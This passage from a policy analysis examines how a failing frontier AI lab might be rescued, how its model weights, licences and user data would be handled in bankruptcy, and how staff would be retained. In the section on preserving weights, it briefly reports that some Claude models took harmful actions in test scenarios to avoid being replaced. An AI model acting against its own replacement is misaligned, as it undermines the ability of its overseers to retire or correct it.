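A forced takeover would be the hardest kind of rescue to arrange. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress hadn't authorised it. The government would also have to pay the owners fair compensation, though that might not be much if the lab was insolvent. Existing laws let regulators take over a failing bank, but none gives them that power over AI companies.

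### How the government rescued GM and Chrysler

The car-maker rescues show how a president can find money after Congress refuses it. General Motors and Chrysler were running out of cash in late 2008. A rescue bill passed the House but failed in the Senate on 11 December. Eight days later, President Bush announced loans of $13.4 billion for GM and $4 billion for Chrysler, using the $700 billion that Congress had approved in October for troubled financial institutions. It was doubtful whether a car company could count as a financial institution, and no court definitively settled the question.

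The loans kept the companies running but didn't fix their problems. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected both companies' recovery plans and forced out GM's chief executive. It then sent both companies through Chapter 11 bankruptcy, with the government as lender.

GM filed on 1 June. The Treasury lent it about $30 billion for the bankruptcy when no private lender would. A new company controlled by the Treasury then bought the good factories and brands, paying largely by cancelling government loans. The old company kept the unwanted plants and most of the debts. The sale closed on 10 July, less than six weeks after the filing.

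The government put about $49.5 billion into GM and received about 61% of the new company. A healthcare trust for retired workers got 17.5%, Canadian governments got about 12%, and the old bondholders got 10%. The old shareholders got nothing. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion.

Chrysler went through a similar sale that spring. The Italian car maker Fiat took over its management and received an initial 20% stake without paying cash. Secured lenders got about 29 cents on the dollar, while the retired workers' trust, whose claim wasn't secured, became the largest shareholder. Some pension funds argued that the government had overridden the normal order of payment to favour a political ally. Defenders of the sale replied that the new company needed its workers and that nobody else had offered the lenders more. The Supreme Court declined to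 block the sale.

A government could use the same method on a lab, which would cost far less than paying all of the lab's bills. In the earlier runway example, keeping the lab out of bankruptcy for a year would cost the government $22 billion, while funding a three-month bankruptcy might cost less than $2 billion plus legal fees. The computing suppliers would bear most of the difference, so the government might have to decide whether to help them too.

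The comparison with GM is weaker after the sale, because GM could make money once it had shed its old costs and car sales recovered, but a lab must also keep paying for new models to stay at the frontier. The $49.5 billion that went into GM would cover about 15 months of OpenAI's cash burn at the rate expected for 2027. The government would then have to find more money, sell its stake or let the lab fall behind.

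Nor could a president use the same fund again, because Congress ended the authority for new spending from it in 2010.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the government acquired about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel without a new vote in Congress. Intel was losing ground to foreign competitors but wasn't insolvent or short of cash (The D&O Diary, *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes*, 2026). The government presented the deal as industrial policy.

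The government had already promised Intel the money, but took shares in return for paying it. The money was $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government also got the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gave up majority control of its manufacturing business.

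This gave Intel the same cash on worse terms. According to a court filing described in Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*, the share price appears to have come from dividing the unpaid awards by the number of shares in a 9.9% stake, which would mean that nobody had valued the shares.

An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in March 2026 over Intel's sale of a 10% stake to the US government. He argues that no law authorised the deal and that the government extorted the shares. The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

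Board papers unsealed in the case support the claim that Intel felt it had little choice. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. The papers also contain a warning that "rejection will have consequences" and mention the benefits of a friend in the administration, including help with customers. These are notes prepared for the board, and the full record of its meetings is still sealed.

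The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to support the board's candidates for director. These terms seem to limit political control, and they also protect the directors from other shareholders. A lab's managers might accept similar terms because state money would help them keep their jobs.

The Intel deal is a poor guide to how much government money a lab could get. The $8.9 billion Intel received would last OpenAI less than three months at its 2027 burn rate. OpenAI also has no comparable unpaid federal grants that the government could turn into an investment.

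In both the Intel and car-maker deals, the executive used money that Congress had approved for another purpose. Predicting a rescue therefore means considering which funds are available at the time and how far the administration is willing to stretch the rules, as well as whether Congress would pass a new law.

### Keeping the service running without saving the company

Britain has a procedure called special administration for companies whose customers can't easily do without them, in industries such as energy and water. The people running an ordinary insolvency work mainly for creditors, but in special administration their main duty is to keep the service going until the company recovers or another company takes over. The government can lend money for this purpose, and the owners have no right to be rescued.

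The British energy supplier Bulb entered special administration in November 2021, after wholesale gas prices had risen far above what it could charge. The regulator had moved the customers of many smaller failed suppliers directly to competitors, but Bulb's roughly 1.5 million customers were too many for a rival to take on at once. The government lent the administrators money to buy energy, and a competitor, Octopus, took over the customers in December 2022.

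Special administration is useful mainly as a model for a new law, because it doesn't cover AI companies and Britain would have little reason to use it for an American lab. Under such a law, an administrator could keep a lab's existing models available, retain the staff who secure and operate them, and stop training new ones. In the runway example, the lab would burn about $7 billion a year, or roughly $600 million a month, if it stopped training and didn't have to pay for the idle computers. Covering that loss would give customers time to move and cost much less than keeping the lab at the frontier.

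US law requires the court in a railway's bankruptcy to consider the public interest as well as the interests of creditors. Congress could extend that principle to AI services.

Parliament can also act quickly. In April 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner was preparing to close the company's blast furnaces, which are very hard to restart. Parliament met on a Saturday and that day gave the government power to direct the company's operations without buying it. A lab might need equally fast action if its security staff were about to leave.

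### France, the Gulf and China

Other governments have usually put money into their AI developers early instead of waiting for a crisis.

France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, has bought shares in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, alongside private investors. It contributed a small part of the €1.7 billion round in September 2025, which the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led. That was ordinary investment in a growing company, so France's treatment of Atos, a heavily indebted computing company, is more relevant to a failing lab. In 2025 the state agreed to buy Atos's supercomputer business for up to €410 million, because France relies on those machines to simulate nuclear weapons. It left the rest of Atos to the company's creditors and private investors. A government could likewise buy only the parts of a lab it considers essential.

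The Gulf states have built AI developers that were state-owned from the start. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and Abu Dhabi's government funds the research institute behind the Falcon models. If one of these runs short of money, its owner can put in more, as Google's parent can. Gulf funds have also invested in American labs but have no obligation to rescue them.

China supports its developers through state investment funds, subsidised computing and local governments. In March 2025, funds tied to several cities invested in the model developer Zhipu. But Beijing doesn't protect every investor. The chip group Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court restructuring. A state-backed consortium took it over in 2022, and its factories and technology survived.

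None of these cases involved a frontier developer close to failure.

### The case for a rescue

Supporters of a rescue argue that frontier AI matters too much to national security to depend on investor sentiment. After Friar's remark, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that a backstop "is not as insane as it sounds" (Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*). Hashim reasoned that if winning an AI race against China is vital, public money is the natural result.

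The US government has rescued a defence company before. In 1971, Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed, which built important military planes. The Senate approved the guarantee by one vote, and Lockheed eventually repaid the loans.

Leicht doubts that a lab could use this argument after a crash, because people would ask why the company had missed its revenue forecasts if AI was so important. But a lab can fail because it ordered too much computing capacity or borrowed at the wrong time, and neither would show that its models were useless. A better objection is that national security may require a strong American developer, but not this particular one. Sacks made that point in 2025, and it is strongest while rivals still have funding.

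Leicht also responds to Sacks, arguing that OpenAI is so closely tied to the rest of the industry, through contracts and investors' confidence, that its failure might cause other companies to fail. West told a Senate committee in June that many of OpenAI's suppliers also depend on deals with each other, so one broken contract could lead to more (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, 2026). West opposes a bailout and wants regulators to act before a crisis.

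If the fear is financial contagion, the government might do better to help the lenders or suppliers in danger than to pay for a lab's next training run. Much of the spending, as Leicht notes, is on data centres and chips that nobody has built yet, so some commitments could disappear without destroying anything. The size of the remaining losses would depend heavily on whether other tenants wanted the computers.

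People and businesses that rely on a lab's models have a stronger claim to temporary help. A hospital or a software company might need months to test a replacement. But that is only a reason to keep the current models running, and special administration could do that even if shareholders lost everything.

Finally, a government might fear that model weights would end up with a hostile state or a criminal group. It can already try to prevent this by blocking a foreign purchase or applying export controls. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of an order to keep the technology from foreign nationals, and the government lifted the restrictions within weeks. But a bankrupt lab would still have to pay people to guard its computers, so it might need public money for security even if it got none for anything else.

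### The case against a rescue

The main economic objection to a rescue is moral hazard, where people take bigger risks because somebody else will bear the losses. This can begin long before the government spends anything. Leicht thinks OpenAI benefits mainly from the impression that the state would save it, which reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing support.

Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of failing within a year, and lenders would recover 20 cents on the dollar if it did. They would have to charge 20% interest to break even. If they believed there was a 50% chance that the government would repay them in full after a failure, they could charge about 9%. On a $10 billion loan, the lab would save about $1.1 billion in a year, without any vote or public debate. It could then afford to order more computers, which would make its failure more expensive.

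Officials can reply that they will wipe out shareholders and remove managers, as they did at GM. That would discourage founders from counting on a rescue, but it wouldn't worry lenders who expected the state to repay them. Avoiding moral hazard would require lenders to lose money too, which would make financial contagion difficult to prevent.

Albergotti argues that no technology company is "too big to fail", because these companies are mostly groups of talented people who can start again elsewhere. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to join Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman. This is a good argument against saving a company for its researchers' sake, but it is weaker in a general funding drought, when few employers may be hiring. It also doesn't account for the lenders who have financed buildings and chips.

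Political control is a more serious problem for a lab than for a car maker. A government that owned a large part of a lab could press it to release a model early, change what its chatbot tells voters, or give the military a capability that the lab had refused to provide. It would also decide whether the lab's competitors complied with safety rules. By December 2026 the federal government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and critics were warning about conflicts of interest.

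Non-voting shares would reduce this risk but wouldn't remove it. The government's influence over Intel came mostly from its power to withhold grants and to help or harm the company in other ways. A lab that needed a second payment in six months would be in a weaker position than Intel was.

Leicht adds that a bailout would be bad politics. The car makers employed many people in Michigan, an important state in presidential elections, while OpenAI employs relatively few people, mostly in California. AI is also unpopular and has critics in both parties.

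### What critics would demand in return

Some opponents would reject a bailout on any terms. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, wants Democrats to reject public funds "under any circumstance". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has said Congress shouldn't consider a bailout if the bubble bursts.

Others leave room for negotiation. Senator Ron Wyden told Quartz that he wouldn't approve help unless "vigorous oversight" was in place first. Warren asked how the administration would ensure that taxpayers, not only executives and shareholders, benefited from any backstop. The conditions could resemble those of the car-maker rescues, which included a large public stake, new management and limits on executive pay. For a lab, Congress might add independent safety checks and a ban on moving the model weights without permission.

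Sanders says that if AI companies fail, "Big Tech oligarchs must bail them out, not taxpayers", as quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a similar rescue in 1998, when it brought together a group of banks that put $3.6 billion of their own money into the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. A president could press Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to do the same for a lab. But they would want something in return, perhaps the lab itself, so a rescue that spared taxpayers could leave the industry more concentrated.

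### When a rescue would be most likely

If one lab failed while its rivals were healthy, a large bailout would be hard to justify. Private buyers would probably be available, and Sacks' argument about replacements would be strongest. The government might still pay for a few months of security and customer service, or relax merger rules to help a buyer.

A general funding drought would put far more pressure on officials, because falling share prices and losses at lenders would affect voters who had never used a lab's products. Even so, many officials would want to help banks and suppliers first. A new Democratic majority takes office in Congress in January 2027, and many of its members have promised to oppose a bailout. They could change their minds in a crisis, as the House did in 2008, when it rejected the $700 billion rescue fund on 29 September and approved a revised version four days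 later, after share prices had plunged.

A lab can't plan around a government rescue. Congress might take weeks to agree, and the lab in the runway example would burn about $1.8 billion a month while it waited. The administration could act sooner with contracts, pressure on private companies and any funds it could justify using, but nothing it clearly has the power to do without Congress would cover a year of losses on OpenAI's scale.

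## What happens to the model weights?

A lab that finds no rescuer still has its model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access can copy the file. By the time a lab fails, other companies may already have copies of its models, and some may have a legal right to use them.

### What a buyer needs besides the weights

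A buyer of the weights would also need suitable computers, people who understand the model, the code that runs it, and the filters and monitoring systems that catch misuse. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, lists other parts of an AI system, including the pipelines that prepare data and the interfaces that connect customers' software to the model. To keep the revenue, the buyer would also need the customer accounts and contracts.

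To develop the model further, the buyer would want the training data, training code and records of experiments, including failed ones. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* adds employees' chat archives and people's ratings of a model's answers, because other developers want human-written text for training. Such records already have a market. In August 2026, Google won an auction for bankrupt Spirit Airlines' data with a $10 million bid, according to Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*.

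Google already has the chips and researchers to run a competitor's model. Google might learn more from the records of how OpenAI trained its models than from the weights. An investment fund that bought the weights would need nearly everything else required to run the model, including staff willing to work for the fund.

### Who owns the weights?

A lab protects its weights mainly by keeping them secret. US law protects a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. The owner can sue a thief, but not a competitor that independently trains a similar model. The protection ends once the weights become public.

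Copyright protection for model weights is doubtful because copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for a work that a machine had generated on its own. The law firm Baker Donelson applies the ruling to model outputs. A similar argument could apply to weights, since an automated process sets their values, although engineers choose the data and the method.

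Weights that a lab trained itself would almost certainly belong to its bankruptcy estate, the property available to pay creditors. But the estate gets no better rights than the lab had, and Morgan Lewis (2026) warns that a company's own code and data may be mixed with material it licenses from others. Most of this legal advice is for companies that build on someone else's model. Chafetz and colleagues exclude companies that both develop and provide their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

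Training data licences could still complicate a sale of the weights. A publisher that licensed its archive to the lab may have the right to end the licence if the lab becomes insolvent. Bankruptcy law overrides many such terms, but not all. Spencer Fane points out that no court has decided whether ending a licence would make a model already trained on the licensed data unusable. If the weights counted as a work derived from the archive, the publisher might be able to demand payment from the buyer or block the sale.

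### How a lender takes security over weights

To become a secured creditor, a lender needs an agreement that identifies the weights, and it normally has to file a public notice in the borrower's home state. If it doesn't file, the bankruptcy estate can usually cancel the lender's priority, leaving the lender with an unsecured claim. Baker Donelson warns that weights may not fit standard descriptions of collateral.

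The lender would also want the agreement to cover later models, because the lab may have replaced the original one by the time it stops paying. In bankruptcy, however, a security interest granted before the filing generally doesn't extend to property the company acquires afterward, so a model trained during the case might be available as collateral for a new loan. The original lender could argue that its security covers the new model because that model came from the old one.

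Chafetz and colleagues also mention newer state rules that let a lender secure a claim on some digital assets by taking exclusive control of them. These rules suit cryptocurrency better than weights, because it is hard to prove that nobody else has a copy of a file. A lender that seized the weights would face the same difficulty and would also have to guard them.

### What Microsoft can do with OpenAI's models

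Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, it has rights to the weights and architecture of OpenAI's models and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. Its rights to models and products last through 2032. They include, "with appropriate safety guardrails", models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

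Microsoft had more limited rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods and to models meant only for internal use. Those rights would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft might therefore have the weakest claim to OpenAI's most advanced unreleased models.

The companies changed the deal again in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence for models and products is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to others. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, up to a cap. The announcement doesn't mention the research rights.

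A company that bought OpenAI's current models would therefore have to share them with Microsoft for years, which would lower their price. Google, for example, would be buying technology that one of its largest competitors could keep selling.

### What Anthropic's cloud partners can do with Claude

Anthropic also depends on large technology companies to sell its models, but those companies' rights are less clear. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

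Claude can't run on a partner's computers without a copy of the weights there, but having that copy doesn't give the partner the right to use it for its own purposes. The contracts that Rijo lists from Anthropic's IPO filing include financing agreements with Amazon and Google but no separate licence for Claude. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon, for example, could keep offering Claude if Anthropic closed.

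### How a licence survives bankruptcy

A bankrupt lab can reject a licence it has granted, just as it can reject a computing contract, and the licensee might then lose technology its business depends on. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code protects licensees of patents, copyrights or trade secrets by letting them keep their rights for the rest of the licence's term if they continue paying royalties. The law firm Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights probably qualifies.

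Microsoft might have little to pay, since it no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. But section 365(n) covers the technology only as it existed just before the bankruptcy filing, and the licensee can't make the bankrupt company update it. Microsoft could keep the models OpenAI had already developed, but it would probably have no right to one that OpenAI finished later. Rejecting the agreement would also let OpenAI, or whoever bought its business, stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would then have an unsecured claim for damages.

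Section 365(n) doesn't cover trademarks. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that when a bankrupt company rejects a trademark licence, the rejection has the same effect as a breach, so the licensee generally keeps the rights it had already received. The same reasoning could let a partner keep using a lab's product names.

A customer that only sends questions to a lab's servers is in a much weaker position, because it has bought a service and neither rule makes a bankrupt lab keep the servers running. Anthropic's partners would have the same problem if they merely resell such a service, but they could probably keep the existing models if they have a licence to run Claude themselves.

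Some customers ask for escrow, where an independent company holds a copy of the technology and releases it to them if the supplier fails. Baker Donelson says this is becoming more common. For a frontier model, each escrow copy would be another target for thieves.

### Five possible outcomes

Until the lab files for bankruptcy, its board makes most of these decisions. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh investors' interests against its public purpose and the people it affects. While the company is solvent, its directors would have some room to choose a careful buyer over one that would pay more.

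| Outcome | Who decides before bankruptcy | Who decides during bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a rival | The board, usually with a shareholder vote | Managers or a trustee, with court approval |
| Continued use by a licensee | The licensee, within its contract | The licensee, if its rights survive |
| Public release | The board | Managers or a trustee, with court approval |
| Storage | The board | Managers or a trustee, then any buyer |
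| Deletion | The board | Managers or a trustee, with court approval if the weights have value |

#### Sale to a rival

A large rival that bought the weights would probably guard them at least as well as a failing lab could. But it may have no use for a second chatbot, as Microsoft said of Inflection's Pi. It could move the customers to its own models and retire the ones it had bought. Users would still have a service, though perhaps not the model they had built their work around. Outside researchers usually study a closed model through its developer's interface, so they would lose access when the buyer switched the model off.

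#### Continued use by a licensee

Microsoft could keep OpenAI's existing models available to its own customers even if OpenAI closed. People who use ChatGPT directly would have to move to a Microsoft product or another chatbot. Researchers could keep testing the models for as long as Microsoft offered them. Attackers would keep finding ways around the safeguards against misuse, and Microsoft would have to maintain those safeguards without the team that built the models.

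#### Public release

Publishing the weights would help researchers most, because they could study the model's internals as well as its answers. Businesses could run the model on rented computers and no longer depend on the lab. But nobody can take back weights once they are published. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't see what they do with it. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, publication is the most dangerous outcome.

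The lab's managers might publish the weights before a bankruptcy, perhaps to stop a competitor from owning them. Creditors would almost certainly object, because few buyers would pay much for a file that anyone can download. They could sue the managers for giving away an asset, but winning wouldn't make the weights secret again. OpenAI's 2025 terms with Microsoft also allowed it to release weights only for models that met certain capability criteria.

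Supporters could instead buy a model to publish it. After the developer of the 3D graphics program Blender closed in 2002, the program's users raised €100,000 in seven weeks to buy the source code and make it public. The weights of a current frontier model would cost far more, but those of an old model might be cheap.

#### Storage

Storing weights costs very little. At a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, two terabytes would cost $40 a month. Keeping the model available to the public costs much more, because chips have to be ready to run it.

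Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company. It gave four reasons. Some users prefer particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement, and Anthropic hoped that keeping the weights would make retirement less threatening to them. Its most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

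Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process that followed from this promise. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the policy for going further than anything he had seen from other labs, but he wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models.

Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". If Anthropic reorganised under Chapter 11, the company would survive and the promise would still hold. If it sold its models and closed, the promise could end just when the weights most needed protection. The buyer wouldn't have to keep models it had no use for unless the sale agreement required it. Anthropic could arrange for an independent archive to take the weights, but the archive would need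 money and good security for as long as the weights remained dangerous.

#### Deletion

Deleting the weights prevents misuse only if every copy is deleted, and Microsoft would have little reason to delete any copies it holds of OpenAI's models. Creditors would object to destroying a valuable asset, and copyright owners suing the lab might need the weights as evidence. Users would lose the model permanently, and nobody could examine it to investigate an accident.

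Regulators can order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Accidental deletion seems more likely for a failing lab. If the lab stops paying for storage, its cloud provider may eventually delete its files, and old models with no commercial value would be the easiest to forget.

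### Guarding the weights when money runs out

A failing lab has to protect the weights from theft while security staff are leaving and potential buyers are asking to inspect the model. Dismissed employees may still have working passwords. The lab can reduce the risk by deleting unnecessary copies and letting bidders test the model through an interface instead of giving them the weights.

Poor security also weakens the lab's legal position. Baker Donelson notes that a company that has cut its security spending and staff may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its weights secret. If a court found those steps inadequate, the lab or its buyer might be unable to use trade-secret law against someone who obtained a stolen copy, though computer-crime laws would still apply to the thief.

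Money for security should be easier to find than money for training. If guarding the weights costs $150 million a year, that is less than 1% of the $22 billion the lab in the earlier runway example burns after its cuts. In bankruptcy, this cost would also rank ahead of the lab's old unsecured debts. The worst case is a sudden seizure of cash, like the one at Builder.ai, because a lab might then be unable to pay its security staff until a court approved a new loan.

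### Taking the weights abroad

Besides blocking a foreign purchase, the government can use export controls to stop a lab from sending its weights to the buyer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, or giving any foreign national access to them, even one employed by Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order led Anthropic to suspend the models for 18 days, until the department withdrew it.

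The department did this through a letter to one company. A Biden-era rule would have put some model weights on the general export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review. Where no sanctions or military restrictions apply, a lab might therefore need a licence to send its weights to a foreign buyer only if it received a similar letter.

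Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law lets the government decide who may use an AI system. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* explains that foreign customers normally use these models over the internet, while the weights stay in the United States. Taking a copy of the weights abroad would be much closer to an export in the ordinary sense, so the government would have a stronger legal case for stopping a foreign buyer from doing so.

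A letter could also disrupt a sale to an American company that employed foreign engineers, and a lab in bankruptcy could hardly withstand 18 days without its best models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach to controlling AI as volatile. Bidders would probably offer less because of that risk.

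### Selling users' conversations

A lab's stored conversations include things people told a chatbot in confidence. The bankruptcy court must consider a privacy ombudsman's report before approving a sale that would break the lab's privacy policy, but the ombudsman can't veto the sale, according to Spencer Fane.

Baker Donelson reports that the court in the 23andMe case looked at the formal privacy policy in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy, rather than everything it had previously said on its website. A lab could try to loosen its policy shortly before filing, although regulators might treat that as deceptive.

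Privacy laws in California and Europe restrict new uses of personal data. Someone who asked a chatbot about an illness didn't necessarily agree to let another company train on the conversation. A lab's files may also contain business customers' trade secrets and its own lawyers' advice, so the buyer would have to sort the files before using them.

Bidders may accept different levels of risk. Google's deal with Spirit Airlines left out customer chats, loyalty records and call recordings. The AI start-up micro1 then offered $12.5 million for a package that included about 16 million chat sessions, according to The Next Web's *AI startup micro1 bids $12.5M for Spirit’s records*.

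In Europe, privacy law might apply to the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If someone could extract people's details from the model, selling it might count as passing on personal data.

### When the highest bidder is a dangerous owner

US bankruptcy law has no specific rule for selling a dangerous AI model. Suppose a rival lab with strong security offers $12 billion for a failing lab's weights, and an American investment fund with little security offers $15 billion. The review of foreign buyers doesn't apply to the fund, and export controls apply only if foreigners get access. Antitrust regulators might prefer the fund, because it has no models of its own.

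The court could still choose the rival. Bankruptcy judges look for the "highest or otherwise best" offer, and they sometimes accept a lower one that is more certain to go through. It is less clear whether they could accept a lower offer to protect the public at the creditors' expense. In the earlier payout example, with $160 billion of unsecured claims, a price $3 billion lower would cost creditors about 2 cents on the dollar, and some would probably appeal.

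The nearest precedent is *Midlantic*, a 1986 case about a bankrupt company that had stored toxic oil. The Supreme Court ruled that a trustee couldn't abandon the contaminated property in violation of state laws that protected the public from an identified danger. A state could use the same argument against a trustee who left weights unguarded, but only if its laws required someone to guard them. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires the largest developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights. A fund that bought a model but had never developed one might not be covered.

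Bankruptcy lawyers have so far proposed mainly private solutions. Baker Donelson recommends escrow and clearer licences, and Spencer Fane wants data licences to specify what happens to the weights if the company closes. Chafetz and colleagues want technical experts involved in AI bankruptcies and consider whether Congress should amend the Bankruptcy Code. These changes would help creditors and customers know what they were getting but wouldn't stop a careless buyer from acquiring the weights.

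Congress could go further by extending existing rules. It could require a safety ombudsman for dangerous models, as it does for personal data, though an ombudsman without a veto might change little. It could also follow the stricter law on nuclear reactors, whose owners can't transfer an operating licence without the regulator's consent, even in bankruptcy. For AI, the government would first have to decide which models were dangerous enough to need approval and what security a buyer must have. It would have to decide quickly, because the failing lab would be paying to guard the weights in the meantime.

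A lab could arrange some protection for its weights while it still had money. If it pledged them as collateral for a loan, the agreement could let the lender sell them only to buyers that met a named security standard. The lender would probably charge more because it would have fewer possible buyers. The restriction would bind the lender but not necessarily a bankruptcy trustee, so it would work best alongside a rule from Congress.

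## What happens to the staff, the safety teams and the safety commitments?

A lab can't stop its staff from leaving, even if it can guard its model weights. If too many researchers go, the lab may never produce a better model, and a buyer will pay less for what remains. The people who test models for dangerous abilities may leave too, and a new owner may not have to keep the lab's safety promises.

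### Why people leave before the money runs out

Labs pay researchers partly in shares, so a fall in a lab's value cuts their pay. Suppose a researcher gets $500,000 a year in cash and $1.5 million in shares. If the shares lose three-quarters of their value, the package falls from $2 million to $875,000. Making up the difference in cash for 1,000 such researchers would cost about $1.1 billion a year. That would shorten the 22-month runway in the earlier example by only about a month, which would harm the lab less than losing the researchers. But suppliers waiting for overdue payments would probably object to large pay rises.

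Employees of a private lab also have few chances to sell their shares. They usually wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff. Current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. A lab that can't find investors to fund its operations is unlikely to find buyers for its employees' shares, so people may leave while the official valuation is still high.

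Rivals can make offers that a lab short of cash can't match. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. If funding fell across the whole industry, rivals would make fewer such offers, and some staff would stay because they had no better option.

Researchers can also raise money themselves. The team behind Stable Diffusion left Stability AI before its rescue, and several of its members founded Black Forest Labs, which announced $31 million of funding in August 2024. Investors could therefore fund those researchers' next model without rescuing Stability.

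Some employees can't risk waiting to see whether the lab survives. Workers on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually have 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job. US law normally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or closure, but a company closing a site can give less if it was seeking money to stay open and the notice would have scared off investors. Staff at a lab looking for a rescuer might therefore get very little warning.

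### Paying people to stay

A lab can promise bonuses to employees who stay until a certain date. If the lab is in bankruptcy, section 503(c) of the Bankruptcy Code strictly limits these bonuses for insiders such as senior executives. The insider must be essential to the company's survival and have a genuine offer from another business for at least the same pay, and the bonus can't exceed ten times the average retention bonus for ordinary employees that year.

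Most researchers aren't insiders, so the court can approve any bonus for them that the circumstances justify. A chief scientist who helps run the company is probably an insider, and might be the person a buyer most wants to keep.

Companies have found two ways around the limit. They can call the payment an incentive and tie it to a goal, such as completing a sale by a certain date, though the court may reject the payment if the goal is too easy. They can also pay before they file for bankruptcy. The US Government Accountability Office found that 42 companies that went bankrupt in fiscal year 2020 had awarded executives about $165 million in retention bonuses between five months and two days before filing. Creditors can try to recover such payments.

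The limit doesn't apply to a buyer that offers jobs on its own terms, so a quick sale is the most reliable way to keep a team together, though only the people the buyer wants will get offers.

### Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf

Employees' fortunes differed widely in the best-known licence-and-hire deals.

| Company | Who moved | Who stayed | Who was paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Almost all of about 70 staff, to Microsoft | A small remainder under a new chief executive | Investors recovered their money; Microsoft gave most staff new jobs |
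| Character.AI | The two founders and about 30 others, to Google | About 100 people | Investors, and reportedly staff with vested shares |
| Windsurf | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others, to Google | About 250 people | Investors and Google's new hires; the rest only after a second deal |

Inflection hired new people and switched from its chatbot to selling AI tools to businesses. At Character.AI, the remaining staff kept running the popular app but relied more on other companies' models.

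Windsurf's staff had expected OpenAI to buy the company for about $3 billion, but that deal collapsed. TechCrunch reported that about half of Google's $2.4 billion went to investors and the other half to pay packages for the roughly 40 people it hired. That averages $30 million each, though the founders probably got much more than the others. Many who stayed at Windsurf, especially recent hires, initially got nothing.

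When Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf, it promised that every employee would share in the proceeds. Within three weeks it had dismissed 30 people and offered nine months' salary to the other 200 or so if they left, according to The Information.

Unpaid creditors weren't competing for this money. At an insolvent lab, a buyer could offer a low price for the technology and generous contracts to the staff. Creditors would object because money that might have repaid the lab's debts would go to its employees. They would object more strongly if the executives negotiating the sale were also negotiating their own pay.

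### What companies have done to safety teams

Technology companies have often cut or reorganised safety teams, but usually not because they were running out of cash.

| Company | What happened | Its finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
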